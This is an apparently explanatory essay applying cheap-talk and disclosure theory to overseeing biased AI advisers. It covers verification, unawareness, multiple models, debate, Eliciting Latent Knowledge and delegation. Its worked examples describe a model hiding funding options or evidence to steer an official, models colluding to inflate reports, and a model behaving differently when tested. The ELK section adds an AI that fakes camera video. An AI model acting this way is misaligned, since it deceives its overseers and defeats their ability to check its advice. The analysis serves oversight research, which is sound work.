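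If the threat of checks makes the model honest, each check only confirms what the official already believes, so she will be tempted to skip it and save the money. Carroll and Egorov note that their scheme with chosen odds avoids this problem. She learns the ratio of the two scores from the odds, but she still needs the check to learn their size.

In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), a sender's best public message becomes less informative as checking becomes cheaper. The sender commits in advance to what it will tell a large audience, and each member decides whether to pay for a check. The result doesn't apply directly to the official, because she reads her report alone and her adviser has made no such commitment. It would be more relevant to a model that gave the same advice to millions of people under a published policy.

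### Payments promised in advance

Buyers who cannot verify a product's quality may still be able to verify its consequences. In Grossman's example, a car's construction is hard to assess, but its breakdowns are easy to observe. If the seller offers less than a full warranty, rational buyers suspect the car.

*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies the general case of such promises. Before the state is known, the adviser, the overseer or both commit to payments that depend on the state and the overseer's decision. The adviser then sees the state and gives advice, which remains cheap talk. After the decision, somebody verifies the state and enforces the payments.

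Suppose a programme is equally likely to be good or bad. The official gains 2 by approving a good one and loses 4 by approving a bad one. The model gains 1 from any approval, so it would recommend every programme. The official would ignore it and approve nothing, since approving blindly loses her 1 on average. Suppose instead that the model's developer promises to forfeit more than 1 whenever an approved programme turns out to be bad, and that the forfeit counts in the model's objective. The model then recommends only good programmes and the official follows its advice, so the developer never forfeits anything. The expected gain is 1 for the official and 1/2 for the model.

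The official could instead promise to pay the model 1 for every bad programme that she rejects, which would leave her an expected gain of 1/2. But somebody would have to find out whether the rejected programmes were bad, and people seldom run expensive trials on drugs they have already turned down. The developer's guarantee is more practical because only the programmes that go ahead need to be checked.

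The overseer cannot raise her guaranteed payoff by promising payments, because babbling remains an equilibrium whatever she promises. Geffner shows that if she commits to her promises first and the adviser responds, some equilibrium always gives the two the greatest possible total payoff, but others may be very bad. In one example, the total is 6 in every equilibrium without payments but can fall to 2 with them. If the adviser commits first, the total cannot fall below that of the best fixed decision, but the greatest possible total may be unattainable.

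An adviser that can keep its contract partly secret may take the whole benefit for itself. Suppose the developer publicly announces that a coin toss will decide whether the guarantee applies, but only the model sees the result. The model then recommends every good programme and half of the bad ones. Following this advice gives the official an expected gain of 0, the same as having no adviser, so she is just willing to follow it. The model gets three programmes in four approved. Geffner proves that with private lotteries like this one, and payments that the adviser destroys instead of handing over, the adviser can do as well as it could by committing directly to a reporting rule. The official should therefore insist on seeing which contract is in force.

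Geffner puts no upper limit on the promised payments. A developer's assets and legal liability are limited, and the harm from bad advice about a security plan could exceed both.

### Proofs that a machine can check

The overseer needs no penalties or promises when a proof is machine-checked. A proof checker such as Lean would reject any false step, so the model's bias doesn't affect whether an accepted proof is valid.

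On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers much as the determinant is. Over ordinary numbers, no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have versions in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Someone who could not have found or even followed either proof can therefore accept the result.

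Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. If the formal definition of a computation left out some methods that mathematicians mean to allow, the theorem might be much easier to prove and would not settle the original question. Someone who knows the field has to read the definitions of the permanent, a computation and polynomial growth, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. If the overseer has an expert write the formal statement before she asks for a proof, a biased model can't choose a convenient statement.

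The official can have software recompute the model's statistics, and a proof checker could confirm that a recommendation follows from stated assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe real patients. She also cannot treat a missing proof as she would treat missing trial records, because many true claims have no known proof.

An overseer can check a forecast against the outcome, but only after the decision has been made, and each outcome provides little evidence. Suppose a model reports a 70% chance of success when its honest estimate is 50%. A single success or failure is compatible with either figure. Even if the true chance is exactly 50%, the overseer needs about 25 similar, independent forecasts for the expected gap between 70% and the observed success rate to reach two standard errors.

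Strategic advice is even harder to check, because nobody sees what the rejected strategy would have achieved. If the defence official adopts a model's security plan and no attack follows, she cannot tell whether the plan deterred an attack or nobody was going to attack.

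## What if the adviser knows of possibilities the overseer has never considered?

The official can check a claim, or discount it for bias, only if the question behind it has occurred to her. If she has never thought that the drug might interact with a common sedative, she won't ask a laboratory to test for it. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes this as a lack of conception rather than of information. An uncertain official gives the interaction some probability, however small, while an unaware official never assigns it one. Piermont, an economist at Royal Holloway, argues that people who are unaware of some of their options choose in distinct ways that no model of uncertainty can reproduce.

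### A third option

Suppose the official knows that the right share of the fund is 0.6 and believes her only choices are to cancel the programme or fund it in full. Cancelling misses by 0.6 and full funding by 0.4, so she funds it in full. The model has information that the manufacturer would also accept a staged contract costing half the fund. The staged contract would cut her squared loss from 0.16 to 0.01, so she would choose it if she heard of it.

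The model tells her about the staged contract only if its bias, *b*, is below 0.15, because only then is the contract closer than full funding to the model's target of 0.6 + *b*. The contract misses that target by 0.1 + *b*, and full funding misses it by 0.4 − *b* (for biases up to 0.4).

If the right share is 0.4 instead, she would cancel the programme. The staged contract is then closer to the model's target than cancelling is, however large the model's upward bias, so the model always mentions it. The model therefore always tells her about the staged contract when it would raise her commitment, but may not when it would lower her commitment.

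An official who knows that manufacturers sometimes offer staged contracts, but not whether this one does, is safer than an official who has never heard of such contracts and so wouldn't know to ask about them. The official who knows of them can call the manufacturer, and the model's failure to mention them gives her a reason to.

### Why withheld evidence stays hidden

Unravelling works because the overseer assumes the worst about whatever the adviser withholds. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) shows how unravelling can fail when a seller's product has two features and the buyer has thought of only one. Suppose a drug is either weak or strong, and either leaves the body quickly or persists for weeks. Persistence makes a strong drug more valuable, because patients need fewer doses, but makes a weak one worse,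 because the side effects last longer. The adviser can prove how strong or persistent the drug is but cannot forge evidence, and it favours the largest commitment it can get. The overseer has never thought about persistence and treats every drug as one that leaves the body quickly.

| Drug | Right share | What the model proves | What she commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, persists | 0.1 | Strength only | 0.3 |
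| Weak, leaves quickly | 0.3 | Strength only | 0.3 |
| Strong, leaves quickly | 0.6 | Strength only | 0.6 |
| Strong, persists | 0.8 | Both features | 0.8 |

If the official knew about persistence, unravelling would reveal the right share every time. The unaware official still learns how strong the drug is, because unravelling works on the feature she knows about. But she commits three times too much to the weak drug that persists and believes she has seen all the relevant evidence.

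Heifetz and colleagues argue that equilibrium is unsuitable for such cases. It assumes that each side already knows how the other plays, as they might after long experience, but someone whose awareness changes in the middle of a game cannot have had that experience. Their alternative, *prudent rationalizability*, repeatedly discards strategies that are not a best response to any cautious belief. A belief is cautious if it gives some probability to every strategy the other side might still reasonably use. When the buyer is aware of both features, this method also predicts full disclosure.

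Li and Schipper tested the prediction in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, with people playing sellers and buyers. In one treatment, the buyers were uncertain about one dimension of quality and unaware that the other existed. Information unravelled significantly less often than in a comparable game with fully aware buyers.

Which possibilities the overseer has missed also matters. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a government buying a weapon from a contractor who knows more about what could affect the weapon's cost. Before the government offers terms, the contractor can point out cost levels the government hasn't considered. If the government has overlooked only high costs, every contractor with such costs points them out, because otherwise the government would offer too little for him to accept. If it has overlooked only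 low costs, no contractor mentions them, whatever his own costs. Mentioning them would make every contractor look expensive by comparison, and efficient contractors earn more when the government doesn't know such low costs are possible.

### What a new possibility reveals

Ozbay (2007), in *Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty*, asks what an overseer should believe when an adviser mentions a possibility she had never considered. She has no earlier belief about it, so she has to form one from the fact that the adviser mentioned it. Heifetz and colleagues work through a variant of one of Ozbay's examples, in which both sides receive the same payoff.

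| State | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the only one she has in mind | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The announcer either knows which of the three states is true or knows only that all three are equally likely. He can only mention state 2, state 3, both or neither. If he mentions neither, she chooses Left.

Suppose he mentions only state 2. She concludes that state 2 is a serious possibility, and that he wasn't just being thorough while state 1 was still almost certain. If he had known that state 1 was certain, he could have secured a payoff of 3 by staying silent, while mentioning state 2 risked making her choose Middle, which would give him 0. She therefore chooses Middle. If he mentions both new states, she infers that all three are equally likely and chooses Right, which yields 2, while Left and Middle each average 5/3.

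The argument requires both the announcer and the decision-maker to be cautious. An announcer who was completely sure that the decision-maker would choose Left anyway might mention state 2 for no reason, and the decision-maker could then infer nothing from it.

The overseer can ask why the adviser mentioned a state when he could have left it out, but she can't ask why he omitted a state she has never considered. If Left served his objective best in every state, he would never mention state 2, and she would confidently choose Left even when it gave her nothing.

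### Hiding the moderate options

In Auster and Pavoni (2024), *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, the adviser chooses from a list of actions that the overseer permits. The overseer is unaware of some of the available actions, so she cannot list them. The adviser can tell her about more actions before she writes the list. He then learns the state and picks an action from the list.

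Suppose the right share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the model's bias is 0.10. An official who knew every possible level of funding would let the model commit anything up to 0.90. Auster and Pavoni's solution implies that the model does best to keep her unaware of every level between about 0.82 and 0.98. She then has to choose between stopping the list at 0.82, which gives the model too little room when programmes are very good, and adding 0.98. Both are equally far from 0.90, so she is indifferent, and Auster and Pavoni assume that she settles ties in the adviser's favour. (The model could break the tie by revealing a level slightly below 0.98.)

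The model gives up the levels between 0.82 and 0.90 in exchange for 0.98. Losing them adds little to its loss, because 0.82 is never far from a target in that range. When its target is above 0.90, it now commits 0.98, which is much closer to that target on average. Its expected squared loss falls from 0.0027 to 0.0009, while the official's rises from 0.0087 to 0.0095.

The hidden range extends about 0.83*b* on either side of the cap, so a more biased adviser hides more. The official's best protection is to know of an option close to the cap she would choose if fully informed. If she knows that she could permit 0.90, the model gains nothing by hiding levels, so it reveals them all. If the nearest level she knows is 0.87, the model can hide only levels within 0.03 of the cap.

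This manipulation depends on the official's unawareness. An official who knew of every possible funding level, and was unsure only which were available, would permit every level up to some limit. Auster and Pavoni also cite their earlier survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Those who knew less about finance reported that their advisers offered them fewer products, which they perceived as more extreme. This fits the theory's prediction, although the evidence is self-reported.

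### An overseer who suspects that she is missing something

An official advised by a superhuman model would probably suspect that it knew of possibilities she had never imagined, and this suspicion can restart some of the unravelling. Suppose she commits 0.2 instead of 0.3 to every drug that the model proves to be weak, in case it is hiding something. A model reporting on a weak drug that leaves the body quickly now gains by explaining persistence to her and proving that the drug doesn't persist. Silence about persistence in a report on a weak drug is then a bad sign again, at least to an official who has learned about persistence from other reports.

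But the proof covers only persistence. She can't tell whether there is another feature she hasn't thought of, and no document could show that there isn't. If she keeps marking programmes down for that reason, even a model with nothing to hide can't satisfy her, and she underfunds good programmes.

The overseer can ask for a complete list of the options and risks the adviser knows about, but this deters omissions only if somebody might later discover them. Francetich and Schipper describe several procedures that economists have designed for similar problems. Piermont proposed one in 2024 in which an expert decides in each round whether to reveal something new, and the decision maker can use it when she proposes the next contract. Fabian Herweg and Klaus Schmidt proposed another in 2020 in which a neutral arbitrator deals with design flaws that a seller may have known about, and nobody has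 to describe the flaws in advance. This works only if the arbitrator can verify the flaws afterwards, and in practice the parties to such contracts often disagree about the flaws.

If the model can act on the overseer's behalf, she should list the actions it may take rather than the ones it may not. Auster and Pavoni point out that an adviser who may do anything the contract doesn't forbid has no reason to reveal actions she hasn't considered, because she could then forbid them.

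The official can also let the model propose additions to the list once it has studied the programme. Suppose it has hidden the levels between 0.82 and 0.98, and now proposes its target, 0.88. A fully aware official would realise that it would have proposed 0.87 or 0.89 if either had been its target. She would subtract the bias, conclude that the right share was 0.78 and refuse, because the model would then choose 0.82, which is closer to 0.78. An official who has never thought of the neighbouring levels learns only that the model prefers 0.88 to 0.82 and 0.98. On that information, 0.88 is better for her on average than what the model would otherwise choose, so she accepts.

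The official's unawareness therefore lets the model's proposals vary exactly with the state, which would be impossible in equilibrium if she were fully aware. With the gap held fixed, both she and the model gain on average. But a model that expects to make proposals later may hide more at the start to get a higher level onto the first list. In this example, Auster and Pavoni's formula implies that the official gains from allowing later proposals only if she already knows of a level within about 0.12 of the 0.90 cap.

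Finally, she can favour decisions she can undo. Suppose funding the programme in stages costs her 0.05 of the fund in delays, but saves 0.50 if an unforeseen problem comes to light. Staging is worthwhile if more than one programme in ten has such a problem. She can estimate that rate from past programmes without knowing what the next problem will be. The estimate would be less reliable for a plan unlike any humans have tried, and staging helps only if the problem shows up before the last payment.

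### Asking a model what it knows

The official can ask about harm without knowing what might cause it. The question "Will patients be worse off in ten years?" covers interactions and side effects that she has never imagined. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, is about how to get an honest answer to such a question.

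"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then searches for sequences whose predicted video people like. Many of these are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video looks just as good. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have worked out that the swap or tampering would happen, so the information is inside the system even though the camera doesn't show it.

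To get at this information, the developers could train a *reporter*, an added part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "is the diamond still on its pedestal?". They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's calculations and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A *human simulator* instead answers with what it calculates a person who saw the video and the sequence of actions would believe.

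| What happens | Label people would give | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes |

The developers can't rely on human labels for cases like the last, which are the ones that matter. If they train on 1,000 cases that people have labelled correctly, both reporters answer every case correctly, and the training gives no reason to prefer either. If faked videos have fooled the labellers in ten of the 1,000 cases, the human simulator matches every label and the direct translator matches only 990, so the labelling errors favour the wrong reporter.

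A human simulator could be useless to the official even if it has no bias in Crawford and Sobel's sense, such as a preference for larger commitments. If she has already studied the same evidence as carefully as the simulated person, its answer does not reduce her residual variance, however much the predictor knows. A wide knowledge gap can therefore make reports uninformative even when the two sides' objectives do not differ.

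Christiano and colleagues consider training on harder cases, in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the cases herself. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives wrong answers in training. But a reporter that checks all hundred flaws would match the operator's labels without being a direct translator. It could still miss a flaw that no person would have thought of, and the official needs to hear about flaws of that kind.

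Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a human observer would consider possible. Its answers would vary as much as the reward required but be no more informative.

These arguments are about what could happen. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it produces the wrong reporter, because they want methods that still work when systems become far more capable. They are unsure which reporter ordinary training would produce. It may naturally produce direct translation, since the predictor already represents what is going on and the reporter only has to put it into words. That becomes less likely if the predictor's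 concepts are so unlike human ones that simulating a person is easier than translating them.

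## Does it help to consult several advisers with different biases?

Suppose the official asks two models the same question. Both favour spending, each with a bias of 0.12, and neither sees the other's answer. She commits the lower of the two figures they report. If the right share is 0.40 and one model reports 0.40, the other cannot raise her decision by reporting more, and reporting less would move the decision further from that model's target. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium in which she learns the share exactly. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that a fully revealing equilibrium always exists when two advisers' biases point the same way, however large the biases are.

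The result depends on the models answering separately. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan study experts who speak in turn, and find that consulting two experts biased in the same direction is never better than consulting one. If both models have a target of 0.52 and one reports it, the other has no reason to correct the report.

Small errors in the models' readings also undermine the rule of acting on the lower report. Suppose one model reads the trial records as supporting 0.50, while the other's reading may be 0.48 or 0.52. If the first model reports 0.52 instead of 0.50, the official's decision rises if the other figure is 0.52 and doesn't change if it is 0.48. Both models want a higher decision, so both inflate their reports by 0.02.

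### Opposite biases on a single question

Now suppose one model favours spending by 0.12 and the other favours saving by 0.12. Krishna and Morgan find that consulting both experts is always worthwhile when they lean in opposite directions. If the models report at the same time, full revelation is again possible in principle, provided the two biases total no more than half the range. Whether it happens depends on what the official does when the reports differ.

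Suppose the pro-spending model reports 0.51 and the pro-saving model reports 0.50. If the truth is 0.50, the pro-spending model lied, and it gains from any decision between 0.50 and 0.74. If the truth is 0.51, the pro-saving model lied, and it gains from any decision between 0.27 and 0.51. She can't tell which model lied, so to deter both lies she has to commit at most 0.27 or at least 0.74. A disagreement over one hundredth of the fund, which might be an honest mistake, therefore moves her decision by almost a quarter of the fund.

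Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders" and doubts that it is robust. Marco Battaglini's test for robustness supposes that each adviser has a tiny chance of having observed a random state instead of the true one. Faced with 0.50 and 0.51, an official who allowed for such mistakes would choose something close to those figures, and the models would start to shade their reports. With large enough biases, no fully revealing equilibrium on a single question passes the test. Lu (2017) requires robustness to a broad class of such errors and finds that several advisers then reveal only intervals, as a single adviser does, even when the range is very large compared with the biases. (Full revelation can nearly survive some particular kinds of error.)

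The intervals are still better than a single adviser's. Suppose the pro-spending model reports only whether the share is below 0.17, and the pro-saving model reports only whether it is above 0.83. The official then commits 0.09, 0.50 or 0.91. When the share is 0.17, the pro-spending model's target is 0.29, halfway between 0.09 and 0.50, so it has no reason to move its cutoff. The same holds for the pro-saving model at 0.83. If the reports contradict each other, the official can commit 0.50 without giving either model a reason to lie. Her residual variance is 0.024, compared with 0.035 for the best report from one such model. Each model is useful because it reports the facts that count against its own side, which is consistent with Lu's conclusion that one should look for advisers with small and opposite biases.

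### Asking each adviser where it has nothing to gain

Consulting a second adviser helps much more when there are two questions to decide. Suppose again that asthma and eczema have separate funds. One model is biased towards asthma money and unbiased on eczema, and the other is the reverse. The official takes the eczema figure only from the asthma-leaning model and the asthma figure only from the eczema-leaning model. Neither model can influence the decision on which it is biased, so both report honestly, however large their biases are.

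*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that an official can learn the right decision from two biased models for almost any pair of biases. The right shares are a point on a plane, the true point, with asthma on the horizontal axis and eczema on the vertical. A model's bias is an arrow from the true point to the model's target. Moving the decision away from the true point at right angles to the arrow takes it farther from the target, so a model that can move the decision only along that perpendicular line does best to leave it at the true point. Unless two models' arrows point in the same or opposite directions, their perpendicular lines cross at the true point, and the official can locate it by combining one report from each model.

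When a bias affects both programmes, the official has to choose her questions more carefully. Suppose the asthma-leaning model has a bias of 0.4 on asthma and 0.2 on eczema, while the other model is biased only on eczema. She asks the asthma-leaning model for the eczema share. She asks the eczema-leaning model for the asthma share plus half the eczema share, and subtracts half of the reported eczema figure to get the asthma share. If the asthma-leaning model now inflates eczema by *x*, asthma loses *x*/2, and the model's loss is

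$$\left(-\tfrac{x}{2}-0.4\right)^2+(x-0.2)^2 = 0.2+1.25x^2.$$

The terms in *x* cancel, so honesty is best. The eczema-leaning model can change only the asthma commitment, where its objective matches hers.

The method fails if the arrows are parallel, whether they point the same or opposite ways, because both models then have the same line and neither can credibly report the position at right angles to it. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested a simplified version with human players and two possible values on each of two dimensions. Receivers got more information from two senders than from one, though how much depended on whether each sender's interests matched the receiver's on one of the dimensions and on how many messages the senders could choose from.

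### When the money comes from one fund

Battaglini's construction assumes that every pair of reports describes a possible state. That is true if the two programmes have separate funds, but not if they share one. Suppose each programme deserves half of a shared fund, and the eczema-leaning model's reading of the asthma share is 0.02 too high or too low. If the two reported shares add up to more than the fund, the official cuts both equally.

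If the asthma-leaning model honestly reports 0.50 for eczema and the asthma figure is 0.52, asthma gets 0.51. If the model reports 0.48 for eczema instead, asthma gets the full 0.52. When the asthma figure is 0.48, reporting the lower eczema figure adds very little to the model's loss. With a bias of 0.3 on asthma, understating eczema lowers the model's expected loss from 0.0933 to 0.0908, so the model does so.

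The official could deter this by giving nothing to either programme whenever the figures didn't fit, since neither model's objective favours that outcome. Ambrus and Takahashi show that full revelation is possible under arbitrarily large biases only where some state can serve as a punishment for both advisers in this way. They then require that a small disagreement between reports change the decision only slightly. No fully revealing equilibrium meets this requirement, however small the biases, if the possible states fill a region of the plane with a smooth edge and the biases point in different directions.

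Two advisers still keep some value that a single adviser would lose. Ambrus and Takahashi find that, under mild conditions, unless the advisers' biases are exactly opposed, the best equilibrium meeting their requirement conveys at least some fixed amount of information no matter how large the biases become. *Revelation in multisender cheap talk* (2019) shows that, with a restricted set of policies, if a fully revealing equilibrium exists, one can be made to work even when the official is uncertain about the biases.

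### Competition between misaligned models

An official choosing among commercial models won't be able to draw their biases as arrows. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, replace that knowledge with a condition on the whole market of models. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the user of taking action *a* in state *y*, and let *Uᵢ*(*a*, *y*) be its value under model *i*'s objective, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition is that some weights *wᵢ*, none negative and adding up to 1, and some constant *c* satisfy

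$$\sup_{a,y}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

The *convex hull* of the models' objectives is the set of all their weighted averages. The condition therefore requires the user's objective to lie within ε of the hull, up to a constant, so it can hold even when no single model's objective is close to hers.

Their example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours better treatments but also its sponsor's drugs. Suppose there are three drugs, and each model's objective adds 0.3 to the value of its sponsor's drug. Averaging the three objectives adds 0.1 to every drug, which doesn't affect the choice between them, so ε is 0. If the third company has no model, the best average adds 0.15 to two of the drugs and nothing to the third, and ε is 0.075.

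The proof compares the equilibrium with what would happen if one model switched to the most helpful way of answering. No model gains by switching in equilibrium, so the weighted average of their objectives doesn't rise. That average is within ε of the user's own objective, so she can't gain more than 2ε from the switch. She therefore already does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model.

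Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result. All assume that developers commit their models to a way of answering before the conversation starts, so the models' answers are not cheap talk.

In the simplest setting, the user talks to every model and makes the best possible use of what she hears. If a perfectly aligned model could have led her to the best action given everyone's information, her payoff in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what that action would give her.

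In another version, the aligned model need only give her a good estimate of each action's value. This version assumes that she reports her current beliefs honestly in every round and chooses better actions more often, rather than always choosing the best. It also assumes that her information and the models' are substitutes, so that learning one makes the other less valuable. With four possible actions and ε at 0, a result within 0.2 of the best is guaranteed only after more than 10²⁶ rounds of conversation, though real conversations might need far fewer.

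The last version drops these assumptions about information. The user tries out all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best. She gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her.

For example, suppose again that programmes have merits spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the official gains by approving those above 0.6. One model's objective matches hers except that it adds 0.4 to every approval, so it favours approving everything above 0.2. The other model's objective subtracts 0.1, so it favours approving only those above 0.7. Weighting the two objectives by 0.2 and 0.8 makes the bonus and the penalty cancel. Each model offers a rule for what it will recommend, and the official picks the better one.

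| Rule on offer | Programmes approved | Her average gain per programme |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.20 | 80% | 0 |
| Above 0.70 | 30% | 0.0750 |
| Above 0.51 | 49% | 0.0760 |
| Above 0.68 | 32% | 0.0768 |
| Above 0.60 | 40% | 0.0800 |

The principal's ideal rule is 0.60, so the model that favours approvals loses her business if it offers 0.20 while its rival offers 0.70. It can win her back by offering 0.51, which is slightly closer to her ideal, and the rival can then win her with 0.68. This competition ends only when both models offer 0.60.

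Without this rivalry, having advisers with different biases isn't enough to help the principal. In another of their examples, a judge's payoff is exactly the sum of a prosecutor's and a defence lawyer's. She earns 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. If each lawyer ignores the other's existence, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the defence reveals only what maximizes the chance of acquittal. The judge's expected payoff is then 5/3, the same as if she had heard neither lawyer and always convicted, whereas with full information it would be 2.

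The official may also struggle to judge which model serves her best. She can compare models only on decisions whose results she has already seen, and a model might answer differently when it is being tested than when she is relying on it.

### Do the models surround the user?

Collina and colleagues tested how close such averages come to a user's preferences. To represent the user, they had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS data set as an ordinary person would. A hundred rewordings of the same prompt represented imperfectly aligned models. The best weighted combination of these models had about 52% less squared error than the best single model. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, real people's average ratings served as the user's preferences, and the reduction was 71%, or 75% if the weights didn't have to add up to 1. A plain average of all hundred models did worse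 on MovieLens than the best single model.

Another test used OpinionQA, which is based on the Pew Research Center's opinion surveys and includes answers from nine language models. For fifty randomly chosen people in each of four surveys, a weighted combination of models consistently came closer to a person's answers than any single model did. In computed equilibria for small versions of the selection game with up to six models, the user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and adding just one rival often produced most of the improvement.

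The ETHICS result is the least convincing, because one model, GPT-4.1-mini, played both the user and all hundred advisers. Any bias built into the model would appear on both sides and cancel. The MovieLens and OpinionQA experiments avoid that problem. But all three experiments measure average error, whereas the theorems depend on the largest error over every action and state. A combination that is right about most films could still be badly wrong about a few.

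### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more direct contest, in which two AI systems take turns arguing about a claim and a human picks the winner. Each system's only objective is to win, so one's gain is the other's loss. In Collina and colleagues' model, by contrast, the AI systems' objectives depend on what the user finally does, and some systems may share goals.

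Proponents of debate hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A single random check will probably miss one false step in a chain of a hundred, but an opponent that knows where the false step is can point it out to the official. Similarly, Krishna and Morgan find that when two experts are biased in opposite directions, a chance for rebuttal can make full revelation possible.

If the opponent can't find the false step either, the official has to go back to checking steps at random. She also has to recognise the error when it is shown to her. If she tends to find a particular statistical fallacy convincing, training models to win her debates rewards the side that uses it. Honesty is the winning strategy only on questions where she picks the honest side more than half the time.

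Theorists have therefore tried to find which kinds of question an honest debater can win without unlimited computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras studied this in 2024 and 2025, assuming a judge who can call on human judgment only a limited number of times. Their 2025 paper is about preventing a dishonest debater from winning by obfuscation. Such proofs take the human judgments as given, so they can't remove an error that the judge and both debaters share.

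### When the models share a bias

Competition and debate both rely on some model having a reason to reveal what another hides. Models trained on similar data by similar methods may have no such differences. Suppose the official consults three models whose objectives add 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 to every approval. However she weights them,

$$0.40w_1+0.45w_2+0.50w_3\ge 0.40,$$

so her own objective, with a bonus of 0, lies outside the hull. There is an equilibrium in which all three recommend everything above 0.20. A model that offered her a stricter rule would win her business, but only by giving up approvals that its own objective favours. She gains nothing from consulting the three. Adding one model with a penalty of 0.10 would put her back inside the hull and secure the full gain of 0.08.

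Collina and colleagues suggest that models might end up with different biases by accident, if developers all aim at the user's objective and miss in different ways. They prove that, with enough such models, the average of the models' objectives is very likely to be close to the user's. With ten actions and ten states, their formula requires nearly 2,000 models to make ε at most 0.05 with 99% confidence. The proof assumes that the errors are independent and centred on the user's objective, and a shared bias violates both assumptions.

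Adding more models helps with a shared bias only if one of them happens to be biased in the opposite direction. Suppose the bonuses are normally distributed around 0.10. If their standard deviation is 0.05, a hundred models have a 90% chance of including at least one with a penalty instead of a bonus. If it is 0.02, the chance is less than one in 30,000. For an official choosing a panel, how differently the developers trained the models therefore matters more than how many models there are.

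The theorems also consider only one model changing its behaviour at a time, so they don't directly rule out collusion. But if the user's objective is exactly a weighted average of the models', any scheme that leaves her worse off must also leave at least one model with a positive weight worse off, and that model has a reason to refuse. Collusion is more dangerous when the models have the same objective. Two pro-spending models with a bias of 0.12 could each report 0.12 too much, and an official who trusted the lower figure would commit exactly what both favoured. They could do this without communicating if each could predict the other's report.

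A shared bias can also defeat Battaglini's method if the official doesn't know about it. Suppose she believes that one model leans only towards asthma and the other only towards eczema, but training has also given both a bias of 0.5 towards spending on anything. She still takes the eczema figure from the asthma-leaning model and the asthma figure from the eczema-leaning one, but each has a reason to inflate the figure it gives her. The models answer different questions, so their reports never contradict each other and she gets no sign that anything is wrong.

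## How far should an overseer follow an adviser whose objectives are uncertain?

A second opinion is no help to an official whose models all share a bias she doesn't know about. She still has to decide how far to act on their reports. The easiest case is a single model whose bias she knows, because she can then let the model decide instead of asking it for advice. Dessein (2002) shows in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that delegating to a better-informed agent is better than asking for its advice if the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

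In the uniform-quadratic case with a bias of 0.1, a model in charge of the fund always commits 0.1 more than the official would want. Her squared error is then *b*², or 0.01, assuming that somebody tops up the fund when the model's target exceeds it. If she keeps control and relies on the best single report, the residual variance is about 0.031. The model's reports are vague because she would correct anything more exact for the bias. Once she can no longer make that correction, the model's decisions follow the facts exactly, apart from the constant excess of 0.1.

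A veto would bring part of the problem back, because the model would have to shape its proposals to win the overseer's approval. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict between their objectives is extreme.

Delegating to the model is better than ignoring it as long as *b*² is below 1/12, or a bias below about 0.29. Setting a cap makes delegation worthwhile at larger biases. If the official lets the model commit any amount up to 1 − *b*, her expected squared error is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, which is below 1/12 at every bias under 1/2.

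| Bias *b* | Best single report | Model decides | Model decides, up to a cap of 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

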